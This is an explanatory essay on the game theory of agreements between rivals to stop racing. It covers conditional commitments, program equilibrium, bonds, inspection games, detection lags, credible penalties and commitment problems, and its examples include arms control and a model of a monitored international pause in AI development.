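Participation in the protocol grew from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations, and *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the complete global phase-out of CFCs to 2010. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, and that for most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs. Some influential states even had reason to act alone, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade rules were needed only to bring in the rest.

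### When each waits for the other

A badly written condition can leave it unclear what anyone has promised. If A promises to stop if B stops, and B promises to stop if A stops, both keep their word if both stop, but also if both race. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Two shops each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other.

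They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment instead of its action. An advertisement must therefore list a price for every advertisement the competitor could have placed. They illustrate this with a divorce in which husband and wife can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible one and is aggressive otherwise. If the divorce is a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant. Each lawyer needs to know only whom the other side has hired, so neither has to wait to see what the other does.

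The pledge between A and B has the same form. It requires A to stop if B has *signed*, which anyone can check before either party acts.

Another solution is to let each party make its commitment depend on what the others do, and add a rule that picks one outcome when several meet everyone's conditions. Heitzig's *conditional commitment functions*, from *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025), work this way. Each party submits a schedule of the most it will do for every combination of the others' actions. This maximum may never fall as the others do more. The rule then selects the largest combination of actions that stays within everyone's schedule.

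For example, suppose two countries each offer to cut emissions by up to 5 plus half of whatever the other cuts. Both schedules allow cuts of 5 each or 8 each. The largest cuts they allow are 10 each, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10, and the rule selects those. If each country instead offers to cut by 10 provided the other cuts by at least 10, the rule selects 10 each rather than zero each.

Heitzig shows that any outcome at least as good for every party as having no deal can be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are poor, so he also considers a stricter test, in which no group of parties can gain by changing their schedules together. The outcomes that pass are those in the *core*, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. In the five-party race, a stop by all five is in the core, since four parties acting alone would get 4 each instead of 6. In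 some races the core is empty, so no outcome passes.

Parties may be able to find such an outcome without negotiating. In Heitzig's simulations, three countries began with no commitments, and every year one of them revised its schedule in response to the others. In nearly all of the 100 runs, the countries came close to the core within 30 years.

### Testing conditional offers

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied a simpler version in which each party states only how many contributors there must be for it to contribute too. A computer then selects the largest group whose members' conditions all hold.

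*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, an earlier working paper by Reischmann (2015), describes an experiment at Heidelberg in which 195 participants played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project that paid 6 points to everyone in the group, including the contributor. Some groups could make conditional offers, and the others could only contribute or not. In half of the treatments everybody benefited from the project and knew it. In the others each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and didn't know who else was in that position.

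| | Conditional offers | Ordinary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit | 81% | 53% |

The table gives the average share of players who contributed in the later rounds, excluding those who got nothing from the project. When everyone benefited, the two kinds of group started at about the same level. Ordinary contributions then declined, while conditional ones rose.

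Conditional offers let a player move towards a better outcome without taking a risk. Suppose three players have each offered to contribute if two others do, and the other two have refused and get 28 points each. Either of those two can switch to "I'll contribute if all four others do", which commits the player to nothing unless everyone contributes, in which case everyone gets 30. If both switch, the computer selects all five. Reischmann's theory predicts that groups will settle only where four or five players contribute, or where at most one of those who benefit doesn't contribute, and every group that settled matched this prediction. But only about half of the individual offers were of the cautious kind that the theory assumes, so it predicted the final outcomes better than the steps groups took to reach them.

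With conditional offers, however, contributions collapsed at the end of the game when some players might not benefit. A few players tried to free ride, which often cancelled everyone's contributions because the others had made theirs conditional. A rule that protects each party from stopping alone can therefore also let one party's mistake cancel everyone's commitment.

In a later experiment, reported in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, players could offer to contribute any amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When they knew each other's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse.

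The computer enforced every offer in these experiments, and players could make a new one in the next round. The results are good evidence that people understand conditional offers and use them well, but they don't provide any evidence that rivals would keep to such offers if the computer didn't enforce them.

### How much conditional commitments can achieve

In theory, conditional commitments can achieve almost any outcome that the parties would accept. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any game with two parties and a finite number of choices. If the parties could reach a pair of average payoffs together, using a lottery if necessary, and neither gets less than it could guarantee itself, then some set of commitment devices makes that pair an equilibrium, even though each party remains free to play without committing itself. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, after an older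 one about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it. In the older theorem, the parties cooperate because they will meet again, whereas conditional commitments work even if they meet only once.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Each device has to respond to the other party's device, so both devices must be visible and impossible to alter afterwards. Both parties must know the payoffs. With more than two parties, those who punish a defector may have to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues treat the devices as mathematical objects, which may have no natural real-world counterpart. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to parties with private information, but only for outcomes in which no party gains by misrepresenting what it knows.

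The theorem also allows too many equilibria. In the race with L = 10, each party can guarantee itself −3 by racing. A joint stop, worth 0 to each, is an equilibrium, but so are continuing to race and a lopsided deal in which B always stops and a lottery allows A to race 40% of the time. The lopsided deal gives A 0.8 and B −2.8, which B still prefers to −3. The parties may therefore both want a deal but fail to sign the same one.

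Cheap talk can help the parties coordinate their commitments. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. They are fairly likely to do so if they talk first. In a prisoner's dilemma, A has no reason to believe B's promise to stop, but it can believe B about which contract B will sign, since B gains nothing by signing a different one. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary paper, claims the stronger result that the right protocol for making commitments can always achieve an efficient outcome.

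Two parties who need a lottery can run one without trusting anyone to toss a coin. Each writes 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope. If the numbers match, the contract favours one party, and if they differ, it favours the other. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other party picks.

Computer programs are the clearest example of commitments that can read each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz supposes that each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing an action. They can both submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so neither gains by changing. This lets the players cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players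 and to any outcome in which each gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself, provided that they randomise independently. The programs must also be certain to finish running, or they might never choose an action.

Comparing texts avoids the circularity, but it is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their texts differ by one comma. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. Without the chance of immediate cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and every program in the chain then copies the cooperation at the end of it. However, the program also cooperates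 5% of the time with a program that always defects.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic instead. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs do find the proof and so cooperate, even if their texts differ.

States and firms have no source code to show each other, but they can write similar conditions into legal texts. Two parliaments could each pass a law that takes effect only when the other passes a law with the same wording. Some US states have done something similar with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an electoral reform that takes effect only once enough states have adopted it. The important difference from a program is that a parliament can repeal its law.

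### Who holds the commitment

Something has to make a party keep its pledge once the condition is met. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether the parties can bind themselves or need an outsider to bind them.

Two firms that sign a contract don't have to trust each other to keep it if both expect a court to enforce it. They do have to trust the court, which may refuse to enforce a contract that restricts competition. States can sign a treaty, which international law requires them to carry out in good faith, but usually no court can compel them to do so. A state can also write its pledge into its own law, as Heitzig suggests for climate commitments. Its rival then has to rely on that state's courts to enforce the law and on its legislature not to change it.

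Parties without a court can post a bond, which is money or property that a party loses if it breaks the pledge. In the race with L = 10, a party that races while the other stops gains 2, so a bond below 2 is too small to deter it. A bond above 4 makes stopping better even if the other party races, because a party that stops alone is 4 worse off than if it had also raced (−7 instead of −3).

A bond between 2 and 4 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With a bond of 3, a party that cheats alone gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it would rather stop if the other stops. If the other cheats, it gets −3 − 3 = −6 by cheating too and −7 by stopping, so it cheats. The critical belief, meaning the probability that the other stops above which stopping is the better choice, is 0.5. A bond of 2.5 raises it to 0.75, and a bond of 3.5 lowers it to 0.25. So a bond that seems large enough to deter cheating may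 still leave each party worrying that the other will cheat.

Bonds work only if each party can afford one worth more than the lead it gives up. Two shops probably can, but a state that expects a lead to decide a war may value that lead more than any sum of money.

The parties can leave the bonds with an *escrow agent*, an outsider who holds property and releases it when certain conditions are met. They must then trust the agent not to steal the bonds, and to judge fairly whether someone has broken the pledge. Each party has a reason to accuse the other falsely if it would receive the other's forfeited bond, and the agent has a reason to find a breach, even if there was none, if it would keep the bond itself.

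Rewards can serve some of the same purposes as bonds. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that pays refunds to member countries for cutting emissions. This gives members a reason to stay and comply, but they depend on the fund's manager to pay as promised.

An automatic contract replaces the escrow agent with a program that holds the bonds and releases them according to fixed rules. The program often runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter. *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests combining such contracts with dominant assurance contracts, so that people rely less on strangers' good intentions. A program can count signatures, hold money and return it if too few parties sign, but it can't observe whether a shipyard has stopped building warships. Someone has to report that, and a false report would release or forfeit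 the bonds just as a true one would. The parties no longer have to trust an escrow agent with their money, but they must still trust the people who wrote the program and the people who report to it.

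## How quickly must cheating be found, and what must follow?

Rivals who will face each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement to stop racing without a court or a bond, because each knows the other may start again if it catches them cheating. This depends on *verification*, meaning any way for one party to check, without taking the other's word, whether the other has stopped. Verifiability is usually a matter of degree, and whether an agreement holds depends on how long cheating could go unnoticed, how often the checks would be wrong, and what the other party could and would do about a violation.

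### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

Take the race with L = 10 again and read its payoffs as yearly amounts, so that T is 2, R is 0, P is −3 and S is −7. The *detection lag*, τ, is the time between one party secretly returning to racing and the other finding out. Suppose the cheat gets 2 a year during the lag, and both parties then race forever at −3 a year each. Compared with the 0 a year it would have got by keeping the agreement, the cheat gains 2 a year during the lag and loses 3 a year from then on.

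A party that cared equally about every future year would not cheat on these terms, but most parties care less about later years. With a discount rate of r, a payoff t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its value. If r is 0.1, a payoff next year counts for 90% of its value, and if r is 0.5, for 61%. A government that expects to lose office soon may well have a high r. In today's value, the gain during the lag is (T − R)(1 − e^(−rτ))/r, and the loss after it is (R − P)e^(−rτ)/r. Stopping holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

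e^(−rτ) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side is the share of a party's total concern for the future that falls after the cheating is discovered. The right side is 2/5 here, so that share must be at least 40%. The lag can be up to about 9 years if r is 0.1, or about 1.8 years if r is 0.5.

The average lag can be longer if its length is uncertain than if it is fixed. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, an average wait of up to 15 years is short enough at r = 0.1, because the chance of an early discovery counts for more than the chance of a late one.

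The condition covers only whether cheating benefits the cheater, so it leaves out S. But if a rival cheats anyway, the honest party gets −7 a year until it finds out. A party that is unsure how patient its rival is, or how well its rival calculates, will want a much shorter lag than the formula allows.

### When a lead can't be undone

Nine years is far too long for most races. The condition assumes that the cheat's advantage disappears as soon as the other party starts racing again, but a long enough head start may decide the race. The *breakout time* is how long a cheat needs to gain a lead that the others can no longer undo. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, for example, could never close a lead that a rival had built in secret.

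Suppose the lead becomes permanent after two years of cheating and is worth 2 a year from then on. A cheat that expects discovery in the third year has nothing to fear from it. At r = 0.1 its cheating is worth 20 in today's value, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. Patience now makes matters worse, since a patient party values a permanent lead more. The threat of renewed racing works only if

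detection lag + response time < breakout time.

Responding to cheating takes longer than it may seem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American government assessment of how to verify limits on strategic nuclear arms. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Each takes up part of the breakout time. A party can respond faster if it keeps its factories ready to restart, but a rival that does the same could also break out faster.

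### Fines and the chance of getting caught

The parties may prefer to punish a cheat with a fine and keep the agreement going. A year of cheating gains a party 2. To deter it, the chance of detection times the fine must exceed 2, so if the chance is 40%, the fine must be more than 5.

The same applies to bonds. To make stopping dominant, a bond must exceed 4 if detection is certain and 10 if the chance of detection is 40%. Larger penalties can make up for poor detection, but only up to what a party can pay or others can make it pay. If nobody can collect more than 5, checks that catch fewer than 40% of cheats don't deter anyone.

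### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

An *inspection game* has an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the theory grew out of arms control work in the 1960s, and its uses now include auditing and environmental surveillance.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates an inspection game with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and checking one passenger costs €2. If the inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked no one, nobody would pay and checks would be worthwhile. Each side could exploit the other if it were predictable, so in equilibrium both act at random. The inspectors check 5% of passengers, which makes the average fine for travelling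 without a ticket equal to the fare. About 3% of passengers travel without one, just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. A higher fare leads to more checks but not to more fare dodging, while a higher fine reduces both.

Avenhaus reports that the Munich figures roughly fitted the predicted rate of checks. Even so, the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors in time.

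In the race, with a fine of 5 and a gain of 2, an inspector who never misses a violation must inspect in 40% of years, and one who catches only 80% of violations must inspect in 50%.

The date of an inspection matters too. In Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, an inspector makes one surprise visit during a period and a perfect inspection at the end of it. The inspected party gains in proportion to how long it cheats unnoticed. If the period is a year and the visit is always on 1 July, a cheat will start on 2 July, but then the inspector should come on 3 July, and so on, so no fixed date is an equilibrium for either side. Even the best fixed date allows six months of undetected cheating. With a perfect test, choosing the date at random by their formula cuts this to 4.4 months on average.

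If the test misses 20% of violations and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the average rises to 5.4 months. A false alarm does harm in this model because the inspected party then knows that the year's only surprise visit is over and can cheat safely until December.

Inspected parties can often count visits even without alarms. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, considers an inspector with fewer visits than periods to cover. The table applies his formula to a party that plans one violation in the next twelve months and shows the party's average gain as a share of the prize for a successful violation.

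| Visits in twelve months | Penalty equal to the prize | Penalty ten times the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 5% |
| 6 | 18% | Under 0.1% |

With three visits, raising the penalty tenfold does more than doubling the number of visits. The inspector also has to save visits for later, so with six visits for twelve months and the smaller penalty, the chance of a visit in the first month should be 41%, not 50%. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector can commit to such a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it is free to cheat, so a treaty with a fixed yearly quota of visits is vulnerable at the end of every year.

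### False alarms and missed cheating

Most tests can be made to catch more cheats only by accusing more honest parties. Suppose an inspector measures a factory's electricity use, which varies by chance around its normal level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Secret production adds 2 units. The inspector has to choose how high a reading must be to raise an alarm. A party pays the fine after any alarm, true or false, so the fine deters cheating only if

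(chance of an alarm if cheating − chance of an alarm if honest) × fine ≥ 2.

| Alarm if honest | Alarm if cheating | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost to an honest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 64% | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 16% | 84% | 2.9 | 0.47 |

The strictest standard of proof misses 63% of cheats, but honest parties pay the least under it, so they should prefer a test that rarely leads to an accusation, combined with a heavy fine. If the parties can't collect a heavy fine, they have to accept more false alarms.

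In a second game by Avenhaus, an inspector chooses whether to verify a state's compliance, and a false alarm harms both of them. Complete compliance is not an equilibrium, because an inspector who was sure that the state was honest would stop verifying to avoid false alarms, and the state would then cheat. Avenhaus changes the game so that the inspector always verifies and credibly announces a false-alarm rate. The best rate makes the state indifferent between complying and cheating, and in equilibrium it complies. Under this arrangement, called *inspector leadership*, the inspector gains by giving up some freedom, although each visit may still come as a surprise.

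### Responding to alarms that are probably false

If deterrence works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. The parties still have to respond to alarms, because a party that expected the others to ignore them would start cheating.

Suppose r is 0.1 and the parties run the test from the middle row of the table once a year. The same test covers both parties, and both see the result. If a single alarm ended the agreement for good, two honest parties would keep it for 20 years on average. Each would lose the equivalent, in present value, of 0.97 a year to false alarms, almost a third of the 3 a year that it saves by not racing. If both instead race for two years after an alarm and then stop again, neither gains by cheating, and each honest party loses only the equivalent of 0.24 a year to false alarms. One year of racing would be too short to deter cheating.

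Two average waits therefore matter for repeated checks. In this example, an honest party goes an average of 20 years before a false alarm, and a cheat goes an average of about 19 months before a true one. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that these averages are enough for choosing a test when the two sides discount future payoffs.

The example optimistically assumes that both parties see the same alarm. States often rely on their own intelligence, so one may retaliate for a violation that never happened, and the other may see the retaliation as an unprovoked breach of the agreement. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four sources of uncertainty in arms races: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Problems of control matter for penalties because a government may be penalized for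 something its forces did without permission.

In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) simulate arms races in which states try to influence each other through what they build, with little or no negotiation. One state makes a cooperative gesture without knowing which of three strategies its rival follows. The rival may match each move, keep building whatever happens, or respond to a gesture with a smaller one, which Downs and Rocke call *cautious reciprocity*.

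Suppose both states build 100 missiles a year and A cuts its production to 60. Under cautious reciprocity, B matches half the cut and builds 80. But if each side overestimates the other's production by 20, B thinks A is building 80 and cuts only to 90. A then thinks B is building 110 and concludes that its gesture has failed. Downs and Rocke include biased perception in their simulations. They comment that a larger bias than the one they use would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

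They also cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily withdraw half of its nuclear forces, for instance by piling 20 metres of earth over half of its Minuteman missile silos, and invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks. If the Soviet Union did, the arrangement would become permanent. Steps this large are harder to misread than small changes in production, and the United States could have reversed this one.

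### Threats that hurt the party making them

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheat believes the other party would impose it. At L = 10, an honest party that discovers cheating gets −7 by staying stopped and −3 by racing, so its threat to race is believable. But suppose A would lose 60 in a disaster and B only 10. If B cheats, A gets −12 by staying stopped and −13 by racing, so A would rather fall behind than race. The party that fears the race more therefore can't credibly threaten to resume it, and B, knowing this, races.

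Even a believable threat to race may fail to deter cheating if the two sides can renegotiate afterwards. Once A has found out that B cheated, both get −3 a year if they race, but 0 if A forgives B and both stop again. If B expects A to forgive, it loses nothing by cheating. This is why Barrett's model of treaties allowed only punishments that the countries would not agree to cancel.

A better penalty is one the injured party would like to impose. Suppose that if B is found to have cheated, it must stop for a year while A races. A gets 2 that year, so it has no reason to forgive B early. B gets −7, but it accepts if refusing means racing for good at −3 a year. B then gets 2 in the year it cheats and −7 in the following year. The penalty must end well before A's lead becomes permanent, though, or B will refuse it. As with forfeited bonds, A would also have a reason to make false accusations,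 so a third party should decide whether B has cheated.

### When a pause shortens the time to respond

A joint stop may become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Gan shows how this could happen when two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI. During the pause, both continue safety research, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but the later a country secretly resumed development, the more computing power it would have and the faster it would advance.

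The follower starts six months behind the leader. Its progress comes partly from its own research and partly from *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion accounts for 81% of that progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. After both countries have kept the pause for a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The detection lag and the response time together must be no longer than the time the follower needs to catch up.

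Gan combines the window with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1 and S is 0.6. Monitoring finds secret development at random moments. If it does so in time, the other country resumes development and both get P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. A 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating worth no more than complying. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to keep this chance at 32%. It costs each country about 0.86 at the start of the pause and would cost 1.8 after two years. But each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither would pay more than that. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months.

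| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window shrinks as well | 12.4 |
| Both commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

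In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to answer if the leader cheats (the leader's window). The fourth row instead treats a secret advance by the leader as decisive once it equals the first 12 months of full-speed progress. Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. The model applies only up to a date of 31.8 months, because beyond that a 36-month pause would end before the follower could catch up.

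The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms. It assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in its simulation the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, because it resumes development when the pause ends. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

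The threat to resume development can also fail. In the simulation behind the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a greater danger than the payoffs in the main example assume. With that figure, the leader would at first rather fall behind than race, so its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. The pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of these dates. The window shrinks whenever an agreement freezes a product but lets the means of making it grow, as when two navies stop building warships but keep enlarging their shipyards. Gan's analysis is partly a test of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A pause that long would need monitoring that gets cheaper or faster over time, or it would also have to limit computing power.

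### Checking an imaginary agreement

Suppose two states agree to stop building a new missile. Their yearly payoffs are those of the race with L = 10, and r is 0.1. Inspectors count large rocket motors at every declared plant that could make them, because each missile needs one and the motors are hard to hide.

A state that cheated for 24 months would have a permanent lead. The other state needs 6 months to restart production, and investigating an alarm takes 2 months, so the alarm that leads to a finding must come in the first 16 months of cheating. A visit to a cheating state raises an alarm 30% of the time, and the investigation confirms 90% of these alarms, so each visit has a 27% chance of leading to a true finding. A visit to an honest state raises an alarm 2% of the time, and the investigation wrongly confirms 5% of these, so one visit in 1,000 leads to a false finding.

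The inspectors could visit each state on a random day in every quarter or in every month.

| | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Visits certain to fall within the 16 months | 4 | 15 |
| Chance of a finding in time | 72% | 99% |
| False alarms, both states together | One in 6 years | One in 2 years |
| False findings, both states together | One in 125 years | One in 42 years |

Suppose first that a finding of cheating makes both states race permanently. Even if a cheat keeps gaining 2 a year for the 24 months before the other state is racing again, getting caught is worth about −21 to it in today's value. Getting away with cheating is worth 20 if the permanent lead is worth 2 a year. To deter cheating, the chance of a timely finding has to be a little over one half, allowing for the harm false findings do to honest states, so quarterly inspections are enough. If the lead is worth 10 a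 year, the chance has to be above 80%, and inspections must be monthly.

Racing permanently after one state cheats would hurt both states, and they would be tempted to forgive each other instead. A milder penalty is for the cheat to stop building for a year while the other state builds. With quarterly visits, this is too mild to deter cheating, because a cheat has a 28% chance of winning a permanent lead. With monthly visits, it deters cheating even if the lead is worth 10 a year. More frequent visits therefore let the states rely on a penalty they are more likely to impose.

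These figures assume that each visit is a fresh chance to catch a cheat. But if the secret plant is somewhere the inspectors never go, every visit will miss it. If there is a 20% chance that the plant is in such a place, monthly visits have only a 79% chance of finding cheating in time. The one-year penalty then no longer deters cheating, and the threat to race forever deters it only if the lead is worth less than about 6 a year. More visits to the declared plants would not help, so the inspectors would need the right to search elsewhere, where each state may have other things it doesn't want its rival to see.

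## Where does an agreement still depend on trust?

An agreement can fail even if it binds each party only once the others are bound, lets inspectors find cheating in time, and makes cheaters lose more than they gain. The parties still have to take some things on trust in the narrow sense, with no check, penalty or visible self-interest to rely on.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can secretly try to build a new weapon, while another watches and can respond by arming or going to war. An agreement would spare both states arming and war, and the watching state can use part of what this saves to reward the other for not building the weapon.

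The agreement's inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating (the *transparency requirement*), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or arm than keep the agreement (the *security requirement*).

For example, suppose a state has ten sites where it could hide banned work, and it can't predict which ones the inspectors will enter. Deterring it takes a 60% chance of detection, so the inspectors must enter six sites. Each site they enter also gives the rival information worth 1 in a war, and the rival would lose 5.5 by breaking the agreement. After six sites, the rival has gained 6, so it would rather break the agreement. Entering five sites would be safe but would not deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. If the information from each site were worth half as much, the inspectors could safely enter all ten.

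Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other state could respond. With perfect monitoring, a violation would only put both states back where they would have been without an agreement. This reasoning assumes that signing doesn't slow the other state's response. A state that has closed its own factories under the agreement can't respond as quickly as it could have if it had never signed, so breakout time still matters when both parties stop.

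Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

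Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made civil aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they could have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

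In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The treaty the superpowers eventually signed relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

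Government papers from these cases show that officials worried about their secrets, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. The Soviet leadership came to see inspections as less dangerous in the same years that its relations with the West improved. The United States wanted Saddam gone, so it might not have kept an agreement that covered only his weapons. Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that share how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

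The best remedy is to reveal less, as the sensor did. Better satellites can make some inspections unnecessary, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with the success of the first strategic arms limitation talks, after a similar proposal failed in 1964. A neutral inspector could limit its reports to whether a state is complying, but then each party has to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret.

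### Promises from a party that will be stronger tomorrow

Two parties may each know exactly what the other wants and still be unable to rely on the other's promises. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon shows how this can happen when power is shifting between them.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 56 a year, leaving it 44. If the declining state values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, even getting all 100 this year would not make up for the later loss, so it attacks.

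Both states would prefer a permanent split, with 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one, to a war now, from which the rising state can expect only 24 a year. But the rising state can't bind itself to accept 40 next year, when it could get 56. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. Evidence of good intentions helps when a party doubts its rival's aims, but it is of little use here.

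Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the parties would save by agreeing. In the example, what the rising state could expect from a war rises from 24 to 56 a year. If the future counts nearly as much as the present, the condition is met, because this shift of 32 is larger than the saving of 20. Powell finds the same condition behind wars in which striking first is a large advantage, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first.

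The condition also applies to concessions that give the other side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that such concessions are safer when made in small steps, since bargaining breaks down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, abruptly shifts the balance of power.

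A similar problem arises when a leader and a laggard are asked to freeze where they stand. Suppose they are competing over benefits worth 10 a year, and the leader now gets 7. If both keep racing, the laggard will draw level in five years, and from then on each will get 5. Racing costs each of them 1 a year throughout. At a discount rate of 0.1, the present values are:

| | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
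| Both keep racing | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Both freeze | 30 | 70 |
| Both freeze, and the leader pays the laggard 1 a year | 40 | 60 |
| The same, but payments end after two years | 31.8 | 68.2 |

The laggard refuses a freeze without payment because it expects to catch up. If the leader paid it 1 a year to freeze, both would be better off than racing, and the leader would have reason to keep paying as long as the laggard could resume the race. But suppose the laggard's engineers have left after two years and it could never catch up. It would then get 2 a year by racing and 3 by staying frozen without payment, so the leader could stop paying. Because the laggard foresees this, it refuses the freeze even with the promised payment.

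One remedy is to pay in advance. A single payment of 5 at the start would give the laggard 35 and the leader 65. Another remedy is to share the sources of power. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the others' reason to attack.

Conversely, the leader may worry that the laggard will grow stronger during the freeze, for example if the agreement halts work on a product but not on the means of making it. By Fearon's reasoning, the laggard might then gain by accepting limits on those means too.

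A laggard also has reason to ask why the leader wants a freeze. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have often sought disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation.

### A danger that nobody can locate

Parties may agree that racing too far will cause a disaster without knowing how far is too far. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

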